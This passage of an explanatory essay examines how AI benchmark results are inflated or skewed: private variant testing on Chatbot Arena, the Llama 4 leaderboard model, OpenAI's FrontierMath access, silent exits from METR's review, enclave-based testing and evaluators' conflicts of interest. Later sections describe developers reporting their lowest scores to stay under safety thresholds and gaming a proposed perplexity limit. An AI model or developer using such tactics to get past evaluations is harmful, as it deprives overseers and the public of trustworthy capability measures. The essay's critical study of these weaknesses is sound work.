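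LMArena's other argument was that the error disappears as new votes arrive after release. This depends on whether the old votes still count. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and then collects 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of the original excess remains if all the votes count, and none if only the fresh ones do. The May 2025 policy labelled a score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. In the table above, ten variants already produce most of the gain.

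Arena adopted a broader rule in September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It now marks a score "preliminary" if a company tested the model anonymously before release, until the model has enough new votes. The rules don't require Arena to drop the old votes, although it can. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

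Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow companies to test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model before its test is finished. The rules don't require anyone to publish how many variants a company tried.

### Who receives the users' prompts

Private testing also gives a company data. Each battle sends a visitor's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model receives every prompt sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A company that tests more variants receives more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

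LMArena countered that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, and that an earlier figure of 8.8% had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models alone and 38.6% with open-weight models included, so the two sides roughly agree on the total. LMArena defended the unequal shares, saying it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Its current policy describes a model's chance of appearing as "typically uniform", with adjustments.

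The paper reports that a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of battles in a single day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka. These are the highest daily shares that any of each company's models reached, in daily samples of as few as 100 battles. A company with more models had more chances to get a high figure, so this comparison is itself partly a best-of-N result.

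To test how much the data helped, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model for the same amount of time, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% and then 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. The Arena data did not raise scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

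LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human votes, so the 112% figure may not carry over to Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Chatbot Arena rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena data, which could have learned to write answers that the automatic judge scores highly. The experiment is good evidence that training on this data helps on Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't show how many leaderboard points it would add. Some benefit is likely, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

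Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, including 88–89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. The official list of retired models had only 47 names. A retired model's score can go out of date as users' prompts change. LMArena agreed to mark retired models, and the May 2025 policy introduced a public list.

That policy also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it. The current rules promise only "a fraction of the data".

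### The Llama 4 that people could not download

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open model and advertised a score of 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, above GPT-4o's score and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the leaderboard version was not the one Meta had released. Meta's launch text, which Willison quotes in *llama 4*, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", but a reader could easily miss those words or fail to see why they mattered.

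LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable, unmodified version of Maverick to the leaderboard. AI News reported that this version did worse than older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the original entry was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta responded that it often experiments with variants, that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LM Arena", and that it had released its open version for developers to customise.

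So the 1,417 was a real score, but it belonged to a different model from the one people could download. LMArena's argument that testing helps companies find their best model doesn't apply here, because users of the open release didn't get the version the voters had liked.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in a Financial Times interview, quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but his account fits what the launch text had disclosed about the Arena score.

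Arena has since written a rule for this situation. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants a score listed before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena still has to discover the difference, but a company can no longer use its interpretation of the policy as an excuse.

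### Choosing setups, rivals and benchmarks afterwards

A company that has only one version of its model can still choose how to test it. Four prompts, three levels of reasoning effort and two ways of grading make 24 possible setups. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The setups' errors are correlated because they all use the same questions. With a correlation of 0.75, the best of the 24 scores would be about 2.1 points too high by luck alone, compared with about 4.3 points if the errors were independent. An extra 2.1 points could be enough to overtake a close rival.

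The number of attempts can matter far more. In the first section's example, allowing four attempts instead of one raised a score from 50% to 94%. A company can choose how many attempts to count after seeing which choice puts it ahead. It could even give its own model four attempts and compare the result with a rival's published score from a single attempt. Both scores would be accurate, but comparing them wouldn't show which model is better.

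Different scoring methods can give different results from the same votes or answers. LMArena offers an option called style control, which tries to remove the effect of an answer's length and formatting. The Decoder reported that the experimental Llama 4 ranked second without style control and fifth with it. There are reasons to prefer either method, since some users do want well-formatted answers, but a company that chooses after seeing both ranks will tend to be more convinced by the reasons for the method that ranks its model higher.

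A company can make its model look better without adjusting anything, by leaving out benchmarks where the model did worse. Suppose two equally good models take twelve benchmarks, and each is equally likely to come out ahead on any of them. Each model then has a 93% chance of leading on at least four, so each company could probably publish a table of four benchmarks in which its own model wins every row. A company can also leave out a rival model that did better.

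Companies have honest reasons to leave out benchmark results. A benchmark may be faulty or irrelevant to the product, and no announcement can include everything. But a company is more likely to look for faults in a benchmark after a bad result. A full description of the test setup doesn't solve this, since it covers only the runs the company chose to publish.

### When a company can leave an evaluation silently

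Outside evaluators can also end up with a selected set of results, even if they are honest about every result they publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to internal models and non-public information so it could assess the risks from AI agents used within the companies.

The nonprofit METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that participating companies could "exit silently", without being named, for any reason until they approved the use of their non-public information. METR prepared a private report for each company before this approval step, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment before deciding whether to stay. Once a company had given its approval, it had no right to block the public report, and METR sent it a draft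 a week before publication only as a courtesy.

Companies with something to hide are the most likely to leave. Suppose ten companies enter such an exercise and three get a bad assessment. If two of those three leave silently, the public sees eight assessments, only one of them bad. The share of bad results falls from 30% to 12.5%, even though the evaluator has published nothing false. In METR's case, all four named companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and left.

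METR openly stated that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced the design, including the silent exit. METR may have needed to offer that option to get four competitors to participate. Even so, it could have reported how many companies began the process, without naming any that left, so that readers would at least know whether the published group was complete.

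### Registering tests, publishing every try and limiting tries

Medical researchers register clinical trials in public databases before they start, partly so that unwelcome results can't go unreported. AI evaluators could do the same. Before running a test, the evaluator would file a dated record of the model version, the benchmarks, the test setup, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the other models to be compared. It would have to publish every planned result or explain why any were missing. It could still try out prompts beforehand, as long as it labelled that work as tuning and kept it out of the final score.

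Singh and colleagues propose that leaderboards publish the score of every submission, including private variants, with no option to retract it, and that companies disclose how many variants they tested. If readers know that a score is the best of 27 and that s is 10 points, they can work out that luck alone could account for about 20 points of it. Arena already has a similar rule for public models. Once it starts testing one, it won't stop the test, and it publishes the score. Extending the rule to unreleased models might expose companies' plans or lead them to stop submitting early versions. Arena could reduce these risks by waiting until a model is released to publish the scores, and by listing the other variants under code names.

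The researchers also propose a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time. With s = 10 points, going from 27 variants to three cuts the expected excess from 20 points to 8.5. But a company that can test three at a time could still test 27 in nine rounds, so the limit has to cover the whole period before a launch, as the researchers also suggest. The leaderboard could then remove the remaining excess by retesting the chosen version and counting only the new votes. A retest corrects a lucky score, but it can't reveal an unfavourable benchmark that the company left out.

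All three remedies work best when someone other than the developer controls access to the test. A leaderboard's operator knows how many variants a company has submitted, and the keeper of a holdout set knows how often it has asked for a score. If anyone can download the benchmark, a developer could run it fifty times in private and then register the fifty-first run, and the first fifty would appear only in its own logs.

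## Keeping test questions away from those who train models

A benchmark maker can prevent much of this by keeping the questions from developers. But good questions are expensive, and developers have the money to pay for them. Testing a model also requires showing it the questions. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, faced both difficulties.

### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath's problems

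In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of math problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it and signed agreements to keep them confidential. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, that most of them believed only Epoch would use their work.

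OpenAI had commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owned them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. Epoch asked for that permission before the benchmark's November release and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December.

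OpenAI said that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, whereas no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning who owned the problems or who could see them.

Many of the mathematicians still didn't know about OpenAI's role. The contract only partly explains this, since Epoch has acknowledged that it was free to tell them an AI company was paying.

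In January 2025, a contractor complained on LessWrong, and Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions" (Fortune, 2025). He also disclosed that OpenAI's agreement not to train on them was only verbal.

Epoch's staff gave different accounts of the holdout set. Besiroglu said that OpenAI hadn't seen it and that it let Epoch verify results independently. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said the team was still developing it. Epoch then clarified in writing that it was finalising 50 problems, and that OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. So the holdout set wasn't finished when OpenAI announced its score. Glazer believed the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

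The economist Paul Romer thought the planned set would be useless. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argues that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same. This is a good objection to calling the set "unseen", although cheating this way would take money, time and the silence of everyone involved. Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

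### Did OpenAI train on the problems?

The public record shows that OpenAI had access to the problems, but not that it trained on them. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, denied that it did, writing that the company downloaded FrontierMath long after it had frozen o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing the final version. If that is true, OpenAI also didn't use the problems to choose between versions, a use that the verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, did not rule out. OpenAI's download records and training logs could confirm this account, but outsiders don't have them.

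Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the 15-point gap between their results is about four times its standard error, and chance doesn't explain it.

There are several innocent explanations, however. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better prompts and tools, or more computing power per problem, and notes that the two sets of problems were different. The ARC Prize Foundation had also tested o3 before release. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes it as saying that the released model was different, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.

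OpenAI had been fairly open about part of this. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in December that the score of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the results OpenAI published that month included a lower score that matched Epoch's later one. OpenAI therefore got its headline figure by choosing a favourable test setup, and the drop to 10% is poor evidence that it trained on the problems.

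A more direct check compares a model's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems whose solutions Epoch withheld. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these figures for GPT-5.4 Pro. Tiers 1–3 are the main set, and Tier 4 is a later set of research-level problems, which OpenAI also funded.

| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch kept the solutions back |
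|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch found that neither difference was statistically significant. The gap on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction a leak would produce, and the gap on Tier 4 is in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's earlier post, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, reports a similar result for GPT-5 Pro, which solved 5 of the 20 held-out problems and 3 of the 28 that OpenAI had.

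This is mildly reassuring, but the samples are too small to rule out much. The 95% range for the gap on Tiers 1–3 runs from about −5 to +25 points, so a leak that raised scores by ten points could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI also had the questions, though not the solutions, for all the Tier 1–3 problems, so Romer's objection still applies to them. On Tier 4, Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions.

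Epoch now discloses the arrangement much more clearly. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Readers can take this access into account when they see a new score. But other developers still can't see the problems that OpenAI can, and disclosing the access doesn't reveal how OpenAI uses them.

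### Who should hold the questions, the answers and the grader

A private benchmark has three parts worth protecting, and each is useful to a developer in a different way.

A developer that has only the test questions can hire experts to solve them, write similar problems for training, or adjust its prompts and tools to suit them. If it also has the answers, it can train on them directly, or score every version of its model in private, as often as it likes, and keep the best one.

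A developer can build a training environment around a benchmark's grader even without having the answers. This is a concern for Epoch AI's newer benchmark of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, where a program checks each proposed solution. Epoch charges a fee for access to these programs, which helps pay for new problems, and promises to grant access uniformly and give nobody exclusive access. This is fairer to OpenAI's rivals than the original FrontierMath deal, although a developer that can't afford the fee is still at a disadvantage.

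For an ordinary benchmark, it is safest if the developer holds none of the three. The benchmark maker or a government agency can keep them instead, as NIST does in its programme of tests on hidden data in a closed environment. Whoever keeps them should be able to say who has had access to each part and when. Epoch's breakdown of 290 questions and 237 solutions is a good example of such a record, but readers did not have it when the first o3 score came out.

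### Running a private test on a company's servers

Evaluators lose exclusive control of their questions when the test begins. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the evaluator has to send each question there. The developer can then record the question and the model's answer. It doesn't receive the official answer, but can try to work that out afterwards with experts or a stronger model.

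Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store what those customers send. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that it isn't clear whether outside evaluators get this option, or whether anyone could verify that a company keeps the promise. Evaluators can't insist on better terms, because companies take part voluntarily.

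Some benchmark makers divide their questions into separate sets to limit the damage from leaks. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, uses a "semi-private" set to test commercial models and keeps a fully private set off those companies' servers. Its makers acknowledge that the semi-private set may leak. They used that set, and not the fully private one, to test o3.

Epoch's tests of GPT-5 Pro show how easily private test questions can reach a developer. The model was not yet available through a programming interface, so Epoch's staff typed all 48 private Tier 4 problems into OpenAI's web app, including the 20 that Epoch was withholding from OpenAI. They also typed the 48 into Google's and xAI's apps. Keeping those 20 from OpenAI then depended on how OpenAI handled data from its app, as well as on Epoch's own security. Nothing suggests that OpenAI collected the problems, and Epoch could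 hardly have tested the model any other way.

If a model's weights are public, an evaluator can run it without sending the questions to its developer. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another provider, Fireworks, "for data security", after checking on public benchmarks that the model did equally well on Fireworks. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch scored a random sample of 100 problems instead of all 290, which made the standard error about 1.7 times as large. This arrangement keeps the questions from DeepSeek, but Fireworks still receives them.

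A company that controls the server can also choose which model answers. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and could supply a different version of its model.

### What simpler safeguards protect

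A company's promise not to keep the questions is meant to protect them after a test. It is worth getting in writing, because a whistleblower or a court can cite a written contract. But the promise doesn't help if the company already had the questions, and the evaluator will probably never find out if the company breaks it.

Rotation, which means replacing some questions before each round, limits the damage from an undetected leak. If a benchmark maker replaces a third of the questions, a company that copied every question last time has seen at most two-thirds of the new test. If the old and new questions are equally hard, the maker can also check for a leak by comparing the model's results on each, as researchers did with GSM8k and GSM1k.

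Limits on repeated tries protect against leaks through the score itself. Suppose a company has 500 multiple-choice questions with four options each but doesn't know the answers, and the keeper reports the total score for any set of answers it submits. The company answers A to everything. It then changes one answer to B. If the total falls, A was right, and if it rises, B was right. If the total stays the same, the company tries C, and if that changes nothing either, the answer must be D. This takes two submissions per question at most, so 1,001 submissions would reveal the whole answer key. A keeper who allows three submissions prevents this. (FrontierMath is much less vulnerable, because its answers are typically large numbers or complicated expressions that nobody could find by trying a few options.)

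Limits also reduce the gain from publishing the luckiest of several scores. That gain is larger on a small test set. On 50 questions, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions with a true score of 50% would score about 11 points too high on average, if their errors were independent. Small holdout sets therefore need the strictest limits, and FrontierMath's planned holdout set had only 50 problems.

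A single-use test gives the strongest protection. The keeper uses each question in one round and then publishes it, so it no longer matters if companies recorded it. Everyone can then check the questions and the grading. But the models have to take the test at about the same time, and someone has to pay for new questions every round, which soon becomes expensive for problems that take experts days.

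None of these safeguards lets an outsider verify which model produced the score or whether it was reported accurately. In principle, technology can make both checks possible without either side revealing its secrets.

### Proving a score without showing the weights or the questions

Bucknall and colleagues call the underlying conflict a mutual privacy problem. Running a test requires both the questions and the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The developer wants to hide the weights from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to hide the questions from the developer.

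One approach uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to look into. A test could work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, grades the answers and outputs only the score.
2. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, which is a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file would change the code, but the code doesn't reveal the file. The evaluator publishes a hash of the questions and answers.
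3. The chip loads the program into the enclave and signs a statement identifying it. Both sides check that this is the program they agreed on.
4. Each side encrypts its file so that only the enclave can open it.
5. The enclave checks both files against their hashes, runs the test, and signs a certificate containing the score and the hashes of the program, the model and the questions.

Anyone can then check that a given model got a given score on a given test, without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the weights. Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. They also have to inspect the program carefully, since a badly written one could leak questions, for example in its error messages.

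In 2024, Trask and colleagues built a working demonstration of an enclave-based evaluation, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as promising but at an early stage. It could only run benchmarks, so it wasn't suitable for open-ended investigation of a model. It also revealed the model's architecture (how its parts are arranged) to the evaluator, though not its weights. Many companies treat their architecture as a trade secret, so this would be a serious drawback for them.

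Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing some of its inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The evaluator sends the questions, and the developer returns the model's answers together with a proof that they came from the committed weights. The evaluator checks the proof and grades the answers. If the proof covers the grading too, third parties can verify the score.

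This avoids relying on a chip's manufacturer, but producing a proof takes far more computing power than running the model. That matters on a benchmark like FrontierMath, where Epoch lets a model use up to a million tokens per problem. The developer also still sees the questions in the procedure just described. Bucknall and colleagues found the same problem in two published designs for such audits, by South and colleagues and by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, which both assume that the model's owner can see the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a company isn't recording an evaluator's questions.

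A neutral intermediary could do much of this without new technology. It would receive the model and the questions, run the test, and tell each side only what it needs to know. Companies would have to give up some control over the evaluation, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary with valuable secrets.

Even a perfect certificate would show only that a model with certain weights produced a certain score, not what the developer trained those weights on. A model that had memorised the questions would therefore get a valid certificate for an inflated score.

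A certificate also can't show that customers get the same model, unless the developer provides similar proof for the version it sells. A company could obtain ten certificates and publish only one. The enclave's operator could prevent this by numbering the certificates, as long as the company can't run the same test anywhere else. A certificate would also be valid for a score based on a wrong answer key.

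### Errors in questions that few people can see

FrontierMath's answer key was wrong far more often than Epoch AI had thought. At release, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be safe. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked these, Epoch released a new version on 12 June with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

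Before the corrections, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. On the corrected problems, it scored 82% and 59%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. The increase on Tiers 1–3 amounts to about 90 more correct answers.

The errors had probably misled Epoch as well. In October 2025, it counted 57% of the private Tier 1–3 problems as solved at least once by any model, and estimated that the models of the time would not pass 70% even with unlimited attempts. In the June correction, 57% of the Tier 1–3 problems needed no change. The solved problems need not be the same as the unchanged ones, since models sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty question. But errors in the benchmark seem to explain part of what Epoch took for the limit of the models' ability.

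The correction also provides some evidence on the old suspicion about training. A model that had memorised OpenAI's copy of the solutions would have repeated their mistakes, and its score should have fallen when Epoch corrected them. GPT-5.4 Pro's score instead rose by more than 30 points, so it probably hadn't memorised many of the wrong answers. The rise is weaker evidence where the mistake was in the question, and it doesn't rule out practice on similar problems. It also isn't evidence about o3. OpenAI's access didn't keep it in first place, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of the corrected rankings.

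Secrecy was one cause of the errors, but problems this hard are difficult to check even in public. One of FrontierMath's ten public sample problems from Tiers 1–3 contained a mistake that Epoch didn't fix until January 2026, almost a year after the date on that set. Several models had been correctly answering the question as misstated. Secrecy kept most of the people who might have noticed the other mistakes from seeing the problems. It also gave OpenAI an advantage over its rivals, because OpenAI could compare its model's answers with most of the official solutions and dispute the ones that looked wrong.

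An outside check doesn't have to expose the whole benchmark. Suppose Epoch had given 30 randomly chosen problems to mathematicians who had no part in writing them. They should have found about two faulty problems if 7% of the benchmark was faulty, and about 13 if 42% was. Thirteen would have been too many to blame on bad luck. Checking 30 problems at several hours each is a lot of expert work, but much less than writing 350 took. Language models can do some of the checking more cheaply. But if the models run on a company's servers, the review may expose the answers as well as the questions.

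Bucknall and colleagues suggest an accreditation body that would assess evaluators without making their tests public. They acknowledge that hiding a test from the developer can limit how much the developer helps the evaluators. After an early evaluation by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can provide much of this help without seeing the test, by giving evaluators better access to the model and more information about it.

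Epoch AI has found a way to do without a secret answer key in one part of mathematics. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 questions linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them unsolved as of August 2026. The questions are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and a model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. There were no known solutions to leak when the benchmark began, and anyone can check a proof. Once somebody publishes a proof, later models can learn it, so each question gradually loses its value as a test. People also have to check that each Lean statement expresses the original question, but they can do that in public.

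## Conflicts of interest and the rules meant to limit them

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which gave Epoch AI a reason to please OpenAI. This is a conflict of interest, a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one result over another. It doesn't show that Epoch distorted any result, and Epoch later published a score for o3 that was less than half the one OpenAI had reported. But a reader who knows about such a tie has reason to examine the result more closely.

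Evaluators can do more about some conflicts of interest than others, depending on what they stand to gain or lose. They can refuse a payment, for example, but they can hardly test a private model without the developer's cooperation.

### Evaluators with something to sell

Developers that grade their own models have the most obvious conflict of interest. A high score brings in customers and investors, and the employees who run the test may own shares in the company. OpenAI's headline score for o3 came from using an unusually large amount of computing power, and Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score from a model that people couldn't download. Neither case proves a motive, but ordinary users could not have reproduced either score.

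Sales also affect which tests people build. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told her that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities. (Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has an interest in finding gaps in other people's tests.)

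Companies that sell training data have a less obvious interest in benchmark results. Developers learn from a low score on a new benchmark that they need better data in that area, and a higher score a year later suggests that the data they bought worked. A seller that publishes the benchmark can gain from both. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, published SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, and OpenAI later recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Scale's researchers also ran the GSM1k study, which found evidence of contamination in a public test set. That evidence could help a seller of private data, although the study also found that the strongest models were barely affected, which did little to support the case for buying such data. Scale had a clear interest in both cases, but it is not clear whether that interest affected the results.

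Some evaluators also train models, including the Cohere researchers who criticised Chatbot Arena. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, trains models that help people oversee other AI systems, according to the menu on its *Governance* page. Findings that existing oversight is weak could increase demand for such tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Hugging Face as a possible future evaluator of Anthropic. Hugging Face trains open models and hosts those of many competitors. None of these interests shows that a result was wrong.

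Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, according to Curi. Each laboratory would gain from finding faults in a rival's models, but it might also go easy on them to avoid a harsh review in return.

Audit firms have a financial interest in the rules for audits as well as in the audit results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises what she calls a giant loophole in the White House's agreement with AI companies and asks who audits the AI auditors. The article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells the kind of accredited assurance the article discusses. Her argument may still be right, but her firm would probably gain if the government acted on it.

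### Shareholders, colleagues and spouses

An evaluator partly owned by an AI company may have a reason to go easy on that company's models or to be harsh on its rivals'. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Three months later, Scale published SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that compared models from Meta's competitors. Again, there is no record that the investment affected the scores.

People also move between AI companies and evaluators. Curi notes that an Anthropic employee left to work at METR, which evaluates Anthropic. She also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers part of the concern, but it also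 matters when he and OpenAI began discussing the position.

Friendships can also create conflicts of interest, but they are harder to list. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

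### Access and donations

Evaluators of private models depend on the developer for access they can't get elsewhere. Even if the company never threatens them, they can see that an unwelcome report might mean less access next time. This pressure is difficult to detect because it can affect what they choose to investigate, before they start writing the report.

METR's work on Anthropic gives some evidence about how much conflicts of interest matter. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers state that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. In another review, published in May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's report on AI research that "we do not think the report adequately supports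 its conclusion". Five months later, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. So METR could criticise Anthropic and still get more access, at least in a year when Anthropic was publicly promising stronger outside assessment. We can't tell whether METR would have been harsher if it hadn't needed the access.

Donors can have stakes in the companies too. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, gets most of its funding from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its rating method. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first among the twelve companies it rates, but has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

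The lower marks suggest that SaferAI doesn't simply flatter Anthropic. But they aren't strong evidence of neutrality, because a biased rater could lower everyone's marks and still rank its favourite first. Outsiders could learn more by applying the published criteria to all twelve companies and checking whether they get the same ranking.

Medicine has better evidence on whether funding affects findings, because researchers there can compare thousands of studies. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often when the manufacturer sponsored them. The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference. Some of it may come from choosing easy comparisons or leaving results unpublished, which could also happen in AI evaluation. AI evaluation has too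 few comparable studies for anyone to calculate a similar figure yet.

### When a low score is the better result

The examples so far mostly concern sales, where developers want high scores. Safety rules can reverse this incentive. If a high score on a test of hacking ability would force a company to delay a model or add costly safeguards, the company gains from a low score.

When a high score would trigger a rule, a company has a reason to report its lowest result instead of its best. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on 500 questions, and a model's true success rate is 52%. In a single run, the model has about a 20% chance of scoring 50% or less. If the company makes ten runs, each with fresh questions, and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to about 89%. The company could also lower the score without falsifying any numbers by allowing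 fewer attempts, giving the model worse tools or leaving out training material that would help on the test.

Evaluators can have an interest in reporting alarming results. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator whose donors fear such risks may find it easier to raise money after a worrying result. A developer might also welcome a report that its model is dangerously capable, because some customers would see that as a reason to buy it. Whether an evaluator is biased toward alarming or reassuring results therefore depends on how readers will use them, and the same evaluator can face pressure in both directions.

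An exchange in late 2026 showed how difficult it is to choose a measure for this purpose. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported a proposal of 30 November by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, adjust the limits over time, and pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. The suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

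perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln pₜ)

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2. A limit would presumably stop companies from going below some perplexity on an agreed text until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

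For example, suppose the limit is a perplexity of 2.0, and a company stops training its model to predict text at 2.1. It then spends the rest of its computing budget on training environments for programming and research. The model becomes much more capable, but its perplexity may hardly change or even get worse. A company could also keep text similar to the agreed sample out of its training data, which is the reverse of contamination. To catch this, a checker would have to look for what is missing from the data.

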